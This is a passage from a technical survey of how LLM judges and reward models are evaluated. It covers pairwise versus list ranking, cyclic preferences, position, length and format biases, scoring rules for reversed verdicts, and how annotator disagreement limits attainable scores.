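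The model therefore reversed its preference in about one pair in seven when it saw the other five responses. Some of these reversals probably reflect close calls or position bias rather than the influence of the extra responses. When GPT-4o wrote out all 21 pairwise comparisons before producing the list, agreement fell to 82.2%.

A verdict that changes when the judge sees the whole list isn't necessarily worse. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 86.8% of pairs when it ranked the list, 85.6% when it compared two responses at a time, and 80.5% when it rated them singly. Wang and colleagues used only pairs on which the human judges were unanimous, so the result may not hold for closer pairs. Ranking the list directly also produced the most position bias of the list methods they tried.

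The ranking of small judges can change completely when the method changes. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* reports results for 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters on 1,313 four-option items from RewardBench 2. The table shows four of these models and the average of all 13. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Rating singly | Comparing pairs | Ranking the list |
|---|---|---|---|
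| Qwen3-8B | 32.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 17.7 | 28.3 | 30.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 15.5 | 23.2 | 29.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.9 | 27.3 | 30.6 |
| Average of 13 | 17.3 | 19.7 | 21.0 |

Of the 13 models, Mistral-7B is the worst at rating responses singly and the best at ranking the list, while Qwen3-8B is the best at rating and among the worst at ranking. All three averages are below chance, so something besides poor judgement must be lowering the scores. Ties may partly explain the low rating scores. The researchers also limited each output to 512 tokens, which may have cut off some models before they gave an answer. The reversals may therefore depend as much on producing a usable answer as on recognising a good response.

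### Judges whose preferences form cycles

Comparing every pair avoids long lists, but the verdicts may not yield a winner. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using the 805 chatbot instructions in AlpacaEval. They took responses from three models at a time and had a judge compare all three pairs in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar.

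GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, had rates of 21% to 23% whichever models it compared, close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce. For more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three verdicts changed with the order of the responses. Position bias doesn't explain all the cycles, though, because GPT-4-Turbo also had some among responses where order changed none of its verdicts.

These rates would be higher for four-option items, because four responses contain four sets of three. If 8.5% of those sets formed cycles, between 17% and 34% of items would contain at least one, depending on how many of them contained two. But a cycle among the losing responses doesn't change which response is best. Both judges are also several generations old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

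Xu and colleagues tried several prompts to reduce the problem. A checklist of criteria helped slightly. Having the judge reason in writing made it less sensitive to order but more likely to form cycles. Allowing ties made both problems worse. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, no cycles remained among the 20 models they compared. Averaging helps with ranking models, but a multiple-choice item concerns a single prompt, so there are no other instructions to average over.

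Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, distinguish two causes of cycles. A judge may be inconsistent on a single criterion, or it may combine several criteria into one verdict. The second cause produces cycles the same way Condorcet's voters do. If the rankings on accuracy, tone and brevity match those of Ana, Ben and Cleo, a judge that prefers whichever response wins on two of the three criteria will have cyclic preferences, even though it ranks the responses consistently on each one. They found that having judges assess each criterion separately reduced intransitivity but did not eliminate it.

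### What a tournament does with a cycle

A knockout tournament always produces a winner, even when the judge's preferences contain a cycle. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) used one to choose among eight candidate answers. In each match, several copies of a judge compare two answers, and each copy judges a different aspect, such as logical soundness. Each copy sees the pair in both orders. The answer with more votes advances, leaving one winner after seven matches.

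If one response beats all the others, it wins the tournament whatever the draw. If there is a cycle at the top, the winner can depend on the draw. Suppose that, among the toasts, A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Whichever of A, B and C meets D in the first round wins the tournament. For example, if A meets D, B eliminates C in the other match and A then beats B in the final.

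Errors also accumulate in a knockout tournament, where the best of eight answers must win three matches. If the judge gets each match right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, that answer wins all three with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. But Guan and Du report that strong candidates rarely lost early. Their method gave the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of task and answering model, ahead of a reward model, a vote for the most common answer, and the same kind of judges approving each answer separately. The tasks were competition mathematics, difficult multiple-choice questions and chess, so the results show that comparing answers can help find correct ones, but they don't show that a tournament finds the response people prefer.

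### Reward models that read all the responses

Reward models no longer have to score each response alone. Yang and colleagues, who created the two MR2Bench benchmarks, built one that reads a prompt followed by all the candidate responses and then gives each response a number. Its training penalty is

$$-\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_i e^{r_i}},$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that Luce's formula gives to the best response. But the model doesn't have to obey Luce's axiom. The formula assumes that a response keeps the same score in every set, whereas here the score can change with the other responses.

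The model reads from left to right, so each response can affect the scores of later responses but not earlier ones. Adding a response at the end leaves the existing scores unchanged, but inserting one at the beginning can change all of them. The researchers shuffled the responses during training so that the model wouldn't learn to favour a position.

They compared joint and single scoring by training two base models both ways on the same 73,000 samples. The first results column in the table shows the average over the four benchmarks that use pairs.

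| Base model | Scoring | Pairs | MR2Bench-Image, four options | MR2Bench-Video, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | Joint | 72.3 | 52.5 | 47.1 |
| Molmo2-4B | Single | 61.3 | 41.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Joint | 71.1 | 58.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Single | 72.0 | 49.6 | 40.6 |

For Qwen3-VL, joint and single scoring are about equal on pairs, with single scoring ahead on three of the four pair benchmarks. On four options, joint scoring leads by 7 to 9 points. This is what one would expect if seeing the alternatives helps most when there are several.

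But the training penalties also differed. The joint model learned to pick the best response from a whole list, while the single-response model learned from pairs with the Bradley-Terry penalty. So some of the advantage on four options may come from practice with lists. Training a single-response model with the list penalty would help separate the two explanations. Yang and colleagues also tested the joint model with a Plackett-Luce penalty, which trains it to reproduce the full order. The model averaged 63.8% over the six benchmarks with that penalty, and 64.8% with the one that considers only the best response.

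### Which systems face a new task

For an ordinary reward model, or a judge that rates responses one at a time, turning pairs into a longer item changes only how the tester counts the results. However, a judge whose output is partly random may give different ratings on a second run.

A judge that compares pairs also does the same task in each call, but its result on the item depends on how the tester combines the verdicts. When those verdicts form a cycle, a tournament and a count of wins can give different answers. For a judge that reads the full list, or a reward model that scores responses jointly, the longer item is a different task, so accuracy on pairs poorly predicts accuracy on lists. GPT-4.1's accuracy, for example, fell sharply from pairs to triplets of research reports.

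Whether it is fairer to have a judge compare pairs or read the whole list depends on how the answer key was made. If annotators saw two responses at a time, a judge that compares pairs sees what they saw, while a judge that reads the list has context they lacked. If annotators ranked a whole list, as they did for MR2Bench-Image, a judge that reads the list works under conditions closer to theirs, although they ranked eight responses and the item shows four. If the key comes from a correctness check, extra context can't make it wrong, and the choice of method affects only how well the judge finds the correct response.

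## Option order, and cues that give the answer away

A model can pass or fail an item for reasons unrelated to people's preferences. A judge may tend to pick whichever response comes first in its prompt and so miss keys that come later. If the key is usually the longest option, a model can often find it without reading the user's request.

### Position bias and letter bias

A judge that keeps choosing the first of two responses may have a position bias, or it may have a letter bias and favour the label A. A tester can tell which by labelling the first response B and the second A. A judge with a position bias will still choose the first response, while one with a letter bias will switch to the second.

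Chujie Zheng and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models favoured particular option letters when answering exam questions, and that removing the letters removed much of the bias. But exam options are usually a few words long, while a judge may have to compare responses of several hundred words.

With longer texts, the layout of the prompt also matters. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, showing each pair in both orders. Swapping the summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout, compared with the 50% expected from a judge choosing at random.

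DeepSeek-V3.1, the judge with the highest rate, systematically favoured one position in each layout. When the article came before the summaries, it chose the first summary in both orders for about 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for about 1%. When the article came after the summaries, it leaned towards the second one. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Letter bias can't explain this, because the preferred position changed while the letters stayed in the same order.

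Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which summary is better. All the summaries were about equally long and quite alike, so the reversal rates are probably higher than for typical preference pairs. However, the pairs with reversed verdicts were barely more similar in content than the others. This gives the explanation little support, but doesn't refute it, because two quite different summaries can be equally good.

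Position bias also depends on which model wrote the responses. When Guan and Du used GPT-5-mini to compare solutions to competition mathematics problems, it picked the first solution 35% of the time if the solutions came from GPT-5.2 and 68% of the time if they came from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. A tester who measures a judge's position bias on one model's responses therefore can't assume it will be the same on another's.

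Position bias can be small in longer lists. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges produced 15,000 rankings, each of five responses. Without bias, each position should hold the top-ranked response 20% of the time. The actual shares ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%.

Order can affect a judge's choices even if it picks each position equally often. Suppose a judge picks the first response in both orders for 20% of pairs and the second in both orders for another 20%. It then picks each position in half of all comparisons, but its preferred response changes with the order for 40% of pairs. This can only be detected by asking again in a different order.

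Reward models that score each response alone can't have a position bias, but those that read all the responses together can, even after training on shuffled lists.

The order of the possible ratings can also bias judges that rate one response at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested judges that choose one of five scores listed in the prompt, and varied the order of the list. GPT-OSS-20B leaned towards the score listed first, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B leaned towards the one listed last, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no bias.

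### How to count a reversed verdict

The easiest remedy is to shuffle the options separately for each item. The judge is still biased towards certain positions, but the bias no longer favours or disfavours the correct answer. If a judge ignores the content of some four-option items and picks the first option, it gets a quarter of them right, the same as by guessing, so position bias pulls its score towards chance.

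Testers often present each pair in both orders, so they need a rule for scoring pairs where the verdict changes with the order. One rule gives credit only if both verdicts are right. Another averages the two scores, so a reversal gets half a point. A third drops reversed pairs and reports accuracy on the rest. The table applies these rules to four imaginary judges.

| Judge | Both must be right | Average | Reversals dropped |
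|---|---|---|---|
| Always says A | 0% | 50% | No pairs left |
| Guesses each time | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Right on 60% of pairs, says A on the rest | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Right on 60% of pairs, guesses on the rest | 70% | 80% | 87.5% |

The last two judges are equally good at recognising preferred responses, but only averaging gives them the same score. The strict rule favours the guesser, because some of its guesses are right in both orders. Dropping reversals favours the judge that always falls back on A, because all its failures are excluded.

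All three rules are in use. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024), a test of reward models for systems that look up documents before answering, averages the results from the two orders. Guan and Du pick a winner at random after a reversal, which gives the same expected score as averaging. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* treats reversals as ties and drops them, but in training rather than testing.

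The choice of rule can change which model ranks first. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested 13 models on choices that software developers had made between two AI suggestions. They report accuracy with reversals counted as wrong and with reversals dropped. Together, the two figures give the share of pairs with a consistent verdict, which can be used to calculate the average. The table shows four models on 500 pairs of code completions.

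| Model | Consistent verdicts | Both must be right | Average (calculated) | Reversals dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.6 | 55.6 | 64.8 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 86.4 | 54.2 | 61.0 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.4 | 41.0 | 59.8 | 65.7 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B (reward model) | 100 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 60.8 |

The small reward model scores highest of the four under the strict rule and lowest when reversals are dropped. With 500 pairs, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the averages of the bottom three are too close to rank. But reversals account for almost all of the 20-point gap between the reward model and DeepSeek-R1 under the strict rule. DeepSeek-R1's 41% is still above the 25% expected from guessing under that rule.

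Averaging over the two orders best estimates how often a judge would be right if asked once, in a random order. The strict rule suits a system that acts only on verdicts confirmed in both orders, but the tester should also report how often the judge is wrong in both. Accuracy that excludes reversals means little without the share of pairs that remain. In chat about code, Atla Selene 1 Mini, a small model trained for judging, scored 63.8% by this measure, slightly above GPT-5's 62.3%. But it gave a usable, consistent verdict on only about 30% of the pairs, against 83% for GPT-5.

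### Rotating longer lists

Four options have 24 possible orders and five have 120, so asking in every order soon takes a lot of compute. As a compromise, the tester can rotate the options, showing them as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so that each response appears in each position once. A judge that always picks the first option then picks each response once and averages 25%, the chance level. Requiring all four answers to be right would be very strict, because a judge that guessed at random each time would pass only 0.4% of items.

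Rotation doesn't balance which response comes directly before which. In three of the four orders above, B comes directly after A, so if a strong response makes the next one look worse, B is at a disadvantage more often than the others. Adding the rotations of the reversed list fixes this imbalance but doubles the number of orders to run.

The extra calls don't always help. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* compared ten judgements spread evenly over the positions with ten judgements in one fixed order. The balanced orders were detectably better in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset and never detectably worse, but the gains came from judges with a strong bias. For a judge with little bias, shuffling once per item may be enough.

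Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction that takes less compute. The tester rotates the options for a small sample of items to estimate how much probability the model gives each letter regardless of content, then divides the model's probabilities on the remaining items by this prior. Suppose the prior is 40% for A and 20% for each of the other letters. On a new item, the model gives A 44%, B 36%, and C and D 10% each. Dividing by the prior gives 1.1, 1.8, 0.5 and 0.5. After rescaling, B has 46% and A has 28%, so the answer changes from A to B.

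This correction assumes that the bias is the same for every item. That may be nearly true for exam questions with short options, but the results for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 suggest that it is a poor assumption for judges, whose bias can change direction with the layout or the source of the responses. A tester would at least have to estimate the prior with the same prompt template and kind of responses as in the test.

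### Length and format

Shuffling the options doesn't help if the options reveal the correct answer. The most familiar cue is length. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examined three preference datasets about images and found that the chosen response was the longer one in 67.8% of pairs in RLHF-V, 59.8% in VLFeedback and 31.5% in POVID. Always picking the longer response would get more than two thirds of the RLHF-V pairs right, and always picking the shorter one would work about as well on POVID. The process that generated POVID's rejected responses often added irrelevant descriptions, and reward models trained on the data learned to associate such descriptions with bad responses.

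*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared preferred and rejected responses in several datasets. The table shows two of them, user votes from Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 verdicts from AlpacaEval.

| Feature | Users: preferred | Users: rejected | GPT-4: preferred | GPT-4: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Contains bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
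| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |

Users and GPT-4 both tended to prefer responses with bold text, GPT-4 more strongly. The comparison is rough because the two groups judged different responses. The figures also don't show that the bold text itself caused the preference, since the models that use it may write better answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of format alone by removing a formatting feature from responses that contained it, leaving 200 pairs per feature that were otherwise identical. With ties counted as half, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs and the version with emojis in 86.8%. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B-v0.1, an ordinary reward model, preferred bold text in 95.5% but emojis in only 15%. Models newer than these 2024 ones may behave differently.

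Reward models can learn such biases from very little data. A reward model trained on data without lists preferred the version with a list in 51% of pairs, which is close to chance. When training included an added 0.7% of data in which only the preferred response had a list, that figure rose to 77.5%.

Length also affected the judges in the study of Guardian summaries. Among first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners averaged only 13 to 14 words longer. Zarei and colleagues then had the summarisers rewrite each summary until it was close to 10% of the article's length, while a program counted the words and reported the deviation. After that, the longer summary won 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more of the article.

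A judge's preference for longer answers is an error only if people don't share it. Mittal and colleagues found that judges favoured longer explanations in chat about code, while the developers favoured shorter ones. Such a judge loses points on those items but would gain points on a dataset whose annotators liked thorough answers, so its score partly measures whether it prefers the same length as the annotators. If the answer key comes from GPT-4's ratings, favouring bold text may raise a model's score without bringing it any closer to human preferences.

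### Source models and planted errors

A response's style can reveal which model wrote it. If most keys come from one chatbot and most distractors from weaker ones, a reward model that favours that chatbot's style will do well. Malik and colleagues found such a tendency when they had reward models built on three families of language models (Tulu, Llama and Qwen) rank eight chatbots' responses to 977 prompts. The reward models built on each family ranked that family's responses higher than the other reward models did. Because all the reward models ranked the same responses, differences in quality can't explain the pattern. The pattern also held among reward models trained on the same preference data.

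The lean was slight and doesn't appear everywhere. GPT-OSS-120b was both a summariser and a judge in the Guardian study, and it showed no overall preference for its own summaries compared with the other judges. Still, a benchmark builder can easily avoid giving one model family an advantage by using responses from many models, as RewardBench 2 does with 20.

Deliberate mistakes in distractors create another cue. In RewardBench 2, some Factuality distractors contain planted errors and the rest contain errors that a chatbot made on its own. Malik and colleagues also tried building the items with only one kind of error. Items with only natural errors were the hardest for reward models, which suggests that planted errors are easier to spot.

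A planted error may be less plausible than a natural one. One distractor for a question about cricket mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes, which doesn't exist in any form of the game. Natural errors tend to be statements to which a language model assigns high probability, and a reward model built on a similar language model may treat them as likely too. An instruction to make mistakes may also change the tone of a response, which gives the reward model a cue besides the error.

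Using only natural errors would have left fewer items, so Malik and colleagues kept both kinds in roughly equal numbers. This is a reasonable compromise if the aim is to rank models. But it makes the Factuality score a poor estimate, probably too high, of how often a reward model would catch the errors that chatbots actually make.

### Hiding the prompt

A tester can detect many such cues at once, including ones nobody has thought of, by removing the prompt and asking the model to choose among the responses anyway. If the model still does much better than chance, the options alone give away a good part of the answer.

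*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) removed the question from mathematics problems and had reward models score the solutions alone. This generally changed the scores less than removing parts of the solution did. The result is not very surprising, because a worked solution usually repeats the relevant numbers and a reader can often guess the question from it. The size of the change also doesn't show how many items the model would get right, since a small change can reverse the order of two close scores and a large one preserves the order if it is the same for every response.

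The same caution applies to tests with a wrong prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, scored responses under prompts that those responses did not answer and measured how far the scores fell. But a reward model might give all four options much lower scores under a wrong prompt and still rank the key first. The tester needs the accuracy under the wrong prompt, as well as the scores, to find out how much an item depends on its prompt.

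*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) splits the reward during training into a part that depends only on the response and a part that depends on the prompt. If the chosen response scores 1.8 higher than the rejected one, and 1.5 of that gap remains when the prompt is unknown, only 0.3 comes from how well each response fits the prompt. The method uses the prompt-free gap, 1.5 in this example, to decide which pairs the reward model learns from first.

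A high score without the prompt doesn't always mean an item is faulty. Some responses are better whatever the question was, because they are clearer or contain no false statements. The fuller reply in the pair about the capital of France looks better than "Paris." even to someone who hasn't seen the question. Such an item may reflect a real human preference, but it doesn't test whether the model can relate a response to the user's request.

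Some items can't be answered reliably without the prompt. In RMGAP, each of four responses is the correct answer to a different prompt, so a reward model that can't see the prompt does no better than chance. The Focus items in RewardBench 2 also rely on the prompt. One asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and its distractors would be good answers to other questions, about the bombing's effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion.

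In a related experiment, *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained reward models on only the first 50% or 40% of each response and found almost no loss of accuracy on RewardBench. Even at 25%, the loss was small. Much of what separates chosen from rejected responses in the training data therefore appears early. It could be a superficial feature such as tone, but it could also be a misunderstanding of the request, which often shows from the first sentence.

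### When more distractors help, and when they hurt

Adding distractors can weaken a cue but doesn't remove it. If the key is longer than a given distractor 65% of the time, always picking the longest option scores 65% on pairs and, by the equal-variance formula, about 41% on four options. Guessing would be expected to score 25%. Choosing distractors that contradict the cues works better, for example one that is longer than the key, one with more formatting and one by the same chatbot as the key. A model that follows any of these cues then has at least one wrong option that fits the cue.

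But if the same process produces all the distractors, the key may be the odd one out. Malik and colleagues describe each Safety item in RewardBench 2 as having one response that declines the request and three that comply. In one example, the key is a refusal to explain how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the three distractors give instructions. A judge that sees all four responses together could find the key by picking the one that differs from the rest. This shortcut needs at least three options, since neither response in a pair is the odd one out.

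An ordinary reward model can't use the shortcut, but it can still pass such items by scoring every refusal highly. The original RewardBench guarded against this by including harmless requests that only sound dangerous.

Editing the key to make distractors has the opposite effect. Suppose the correct response says that Dupont founded a company in Lyon in 1987, and each distractor changes one detail:

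| Option | Founder | City | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dupont | Lyon | 1978 |
| B | Dupont | Lyon | 1987 |
| C | Dupont | Lille | 1987 |
| D | Durand | Lyon | 1987 |

Three of the four options agree on each detail, and only B has the majority version of all three details. A judge could therefore pick B without knowing anything about the company. This wouldn't work with just B and one distractor, because there would be no majority version of any detail on which they differed.

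To avoid both patterns, the key and the distractors should come from the same process as far as possible. If a chatbot rewrites responses to insert errors, it can also rewrite the correct response without inserting any, so that all four options carry the same traces of editing. Using one source model for all four options removes differences between chatbots. Malik and colleagues compared this with mixed sources on the Factuality items. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and scores from the two versions correlated at more than 0.85, so the source model seems to have been a minor cue in that domain.

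Matching is harder when the key comes from human preferences. If a developer shortens a response or strips its formatting after people have judged it, the label still reflects the original version, and people might choose differently after the edit. The developer can match the responses before collecting judgements, or keep only existing pairs whose responses are already similar in length and format. The second option is cheaper but leaves fewer pairs. It also changes what the test covers, because people who prefer thorough answers can't express that preference between two responses of equal length.

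## Ties, disagreement between people, and the highest score a model can reach

Even an item without misleading cues can be impossible to answer reliably if people disagree about it. Suppose 51% of people prefer response A to response B in one pair, and 95% do in another. Both pairs become items with A as the key, worth one point each. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's score is 0.04 higher than B's in the close pair and 2.9 higher in the other. If one randomly chosen annotator sets the key, the less popular response has a 49% chance of becoming the key in the close pair and a 5% chance in the other.

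### What the key leaves out

A 51-49 split may mean that nearly everyone finds the responses equally good and picks one because the form requires it, or that half of people want a joke in the answer and the other half hate it. The answer key is the same in both cases because it doesn't record how strongly anyone felt.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and several other qualities. They then compared the two responses on the same six-grade scale as in HelpSteer3-Preference, with no option for a tie, and wrote down their reasons.

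The ratings and preferences were strongly correlated (0.90), but each contains information the other lacks. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Deriving pairs from the ratings alone would lose those preferences. "Slightly better" can describe two excellent responses or two terrible ones, and only the ratings distinguish these cases.

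People also use the grades differently. In the video comparisons for *WorldJen*, one annotator called the preferred video "much better" 5.2% of the time and another did so 62.6% of the time. The average strength of preference for a pair therefore depends partly on who judged it.

Most datasets don't record why people chose an answer. Someone who picks the shorter answer may like brevity or may have spotted a mistake in the longer one. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had language models infer written principles from preference labels and then apply them to new pairs. The predictions matched about 65% of the labels, so the principles left out much of what drove people's choices.

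### How often people agree with each other

Researchers can measure agreement by having several people judge the same pairs. Ouyang and colleagues did this with the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data and with a second group who had produced none of it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared people's votes on answers to MT-Bench questions. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), two experts judged a sample of comparisons that the site's users had already voted on. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 pairs of research reports, each judged by three experts from a pool of 16.

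| Source | Who agrees with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two training contractors | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two contractors from the second group | 77.3% |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Two people, tied votes left out | 81% |
| *Chatbot Arena* | A user and an expert | 72–83% |
| *Chatbot Arena* | Two experts | 79.4% and 89.8% |
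| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Two experts | 71.4% |
| *WorldJen* | Two annotators | 66.9% |

Experts on Chatbot Arena agreed on 89.8% of comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, but on only 79.4% when the opponent was GPT-3.5-Turbo. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the labeller and on how similar the summaries were. An agreement rate therefore depends as much on which pairs were selected as on who compared them.

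People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called that response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The samples are small, and the difference between those two rates is only about 1.4 standard errors.

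### Why annotators diverge

Much disagreement seems to come from differences in taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets that kept each annotator's judgement. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers excluded pairs where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference.

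The researchers then classified samples of these pairs by hand. The table shows the most common causes, and a pair can have more than one.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, so people would understandably disagree about which is better. In another, the user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response describes the software in the first person, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input.

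Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their examples support this, but a plausible reason for disagreement doesn't show that each annotator would give the same answer again. If the retest results above are typical, some of the disagreement comes from people changing their minds about close calls. Telling the two apart requires asking the same people twice, which few projects do.

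### The human ceiling

Disagreement limits the score that even a perfect model can get. Suppose a share e of the labels goes against the majority view, and a model matches the majority with probability a. The model gets credit when it and the label both match the majority, or when both go against it. If the model's errors are independent of the errors in the labels, its expected score is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

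With e = 0.2, a model that matches the majority 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. A model that always matches it scores 80%, which is the human ceiling. The labels also shrink differences between models, because each additional percentage point of agreement with the majority adds only 1 − 2e points to the score, or 0.6 in this example.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the pairs that divide people are often hard for models too. Suppose half the pairs are clear, with no wrong labels or model errors. On the other half, 40% of labels go against the majority, and so do 40% of the model's choices. If labels and choices are independent within that half, the model scores 100% on the clear pairs and 52% on the rest, or 76% overall. Putting the averages over all pairs into the formula (a = 0.8, e = 0.2) gives only 68%.

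A model can score above the ceiling if it has learned the quirks of the annotators who labelled the test. Ziegler and colleagues warned that this can happen when the same people label the training data and evaluate the result.

### Human agreement is not the ceiling

Researchers sometimes treat the rate at which two people agree as the highest score a model can reach. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* calls the experts' agreement rate of 71.4% a practical upper bound and concludes that its model, at 65.68%, has closed most of the gap. This conclusion probably overrates the model.

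If 80% of people prefer A, two random people agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. But a model that always picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time. The model does better because it never gives a minority answer, while both people sometimes do. In general, if two people from the same population agree at a rate R, the ceiling C for labels from single annotators lies in the range

$$R \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}$$

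For the research reports, this gives a ceiling between 71.4% and 82.7%. The ceiling is 71.4% only if people agree completely on some pairs and split evenly on all the others, and 82.7% if every pair is equally contentious. If a majority of three people sets the answer key, the ceiling could be as high as 92%. Three votes per pair aren't enough to tell which case applies, because all the cases would produce the same share of unanimous pairs.

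This also explains how a judge can seem to agree with people more than they agree with each other. On MT-Bench, with ties excluded, GPT-4 matched human votes 85% of the time, while people matched each other 81% of the time. The range above is 81% to 89%, so a model could reach 85% just by predicting the majority preference well. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, similarly notes that averaging two experts' ratings removes some of their individual variation, so a judge can agree with the average more closely than the experts agree with each other.

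A fairer comparison gives people the same advantage. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared each human rater with the median of the other raters, and the judge with the median of all the raters. It used ratings of code and of texts describing code, not preference pairs. On all three of its benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies scored below the human baseline overall.

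Selecting the items people disagree on most automatically lowers human agreement, which may be why model judges sometimes looked better than people on those items. When He and colleagues replaced the judge with a human rater on the code summaries, that person seemed to have the same advantage. For preference pairs, a tester could similarly leave out one annotator at a time and score both that annotator and the model against the majority of the others.

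### When the key must beat three distractors

Unreliable labels cause more errors in items with more options. Suppose 80% of people would choose toast A over each of B, C and D, which are equally good, and a different person judges each pair. A wins all three of its comparisons with probability 0.8³, or 51%.

If the item builder requires a key to win all its comparisons, B, C or D becomes the key in another 15% of cases. The remaining 34% of sets have no key, so the builder must discard them. Of the sets that are kept, 23% have the wrong key, which is close to the 20% error rate for a single pair. A builder who guesses the missing keys instead of discarding those sets will probably make more errors.

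People who see all the options at once may also disagree about the best one. In a study by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers picked the best of four texts, and the researchers agreed with their choices only 38% of the time on continuations written to sound positive and 46% on summaries. If the labellers and the researchers had the same range of tastes, a perfect model would match a single person's choice between 38% and 56% of the time on the first task and between 46% and 65% on the second, so a model that scores 50% on such items may be close to the highest score possible.

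### Dropping the close pairs

The simplest fix is to remove pairs on which people disagree. Wang and colleagues discarded about 10% of the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference because even the three closest judgements were too far apart. They discarded a further 22% because the average judgement rounded to zero, as it did when two annotators slightly preferred the first response and one slightly preferred the second.

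Keeping only pairs with unanimous labels makes the labels more reliable. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tested this on pairs of grammar corrections labelled by language models. Four people checked 50 pairs with unanimous labels and 50 with split ones. Where they reached a consensus, it matched 77.4% of the unanimous labels but only 57.9% of the split ones.

But it also biases the test towards easy cases. In the earlier example, where half the pairs are clear and half are contested, dropping the contested ones would raise the same model's score from 76% to 100%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only 291 of 821 judgements for its tests, those in which the participant found one response much better, so its results don't show how well a model predicts milder preferences.

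A unanimous vote doesn't guarantee a clear preference. Three people who judge a 50-50 pair will all choose the same response 25% of the time, so keeping only unanimous pairs still lets in some toss-ups with labels that look certain.

Whether to drop divisive pairs also depends on the purpose of the test. Zhang and colleagues recommend dropping them from benchmarks in which a judge compares chatbots, because a judge that consistently favours one kind of response penalises chatbots that follow other reasonable policies. They examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the response that complied. But if the test measures how well a reward model predicts people's choices, dropping such prompts removes many of the difficult cases.

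### Letting people and models declare a tie

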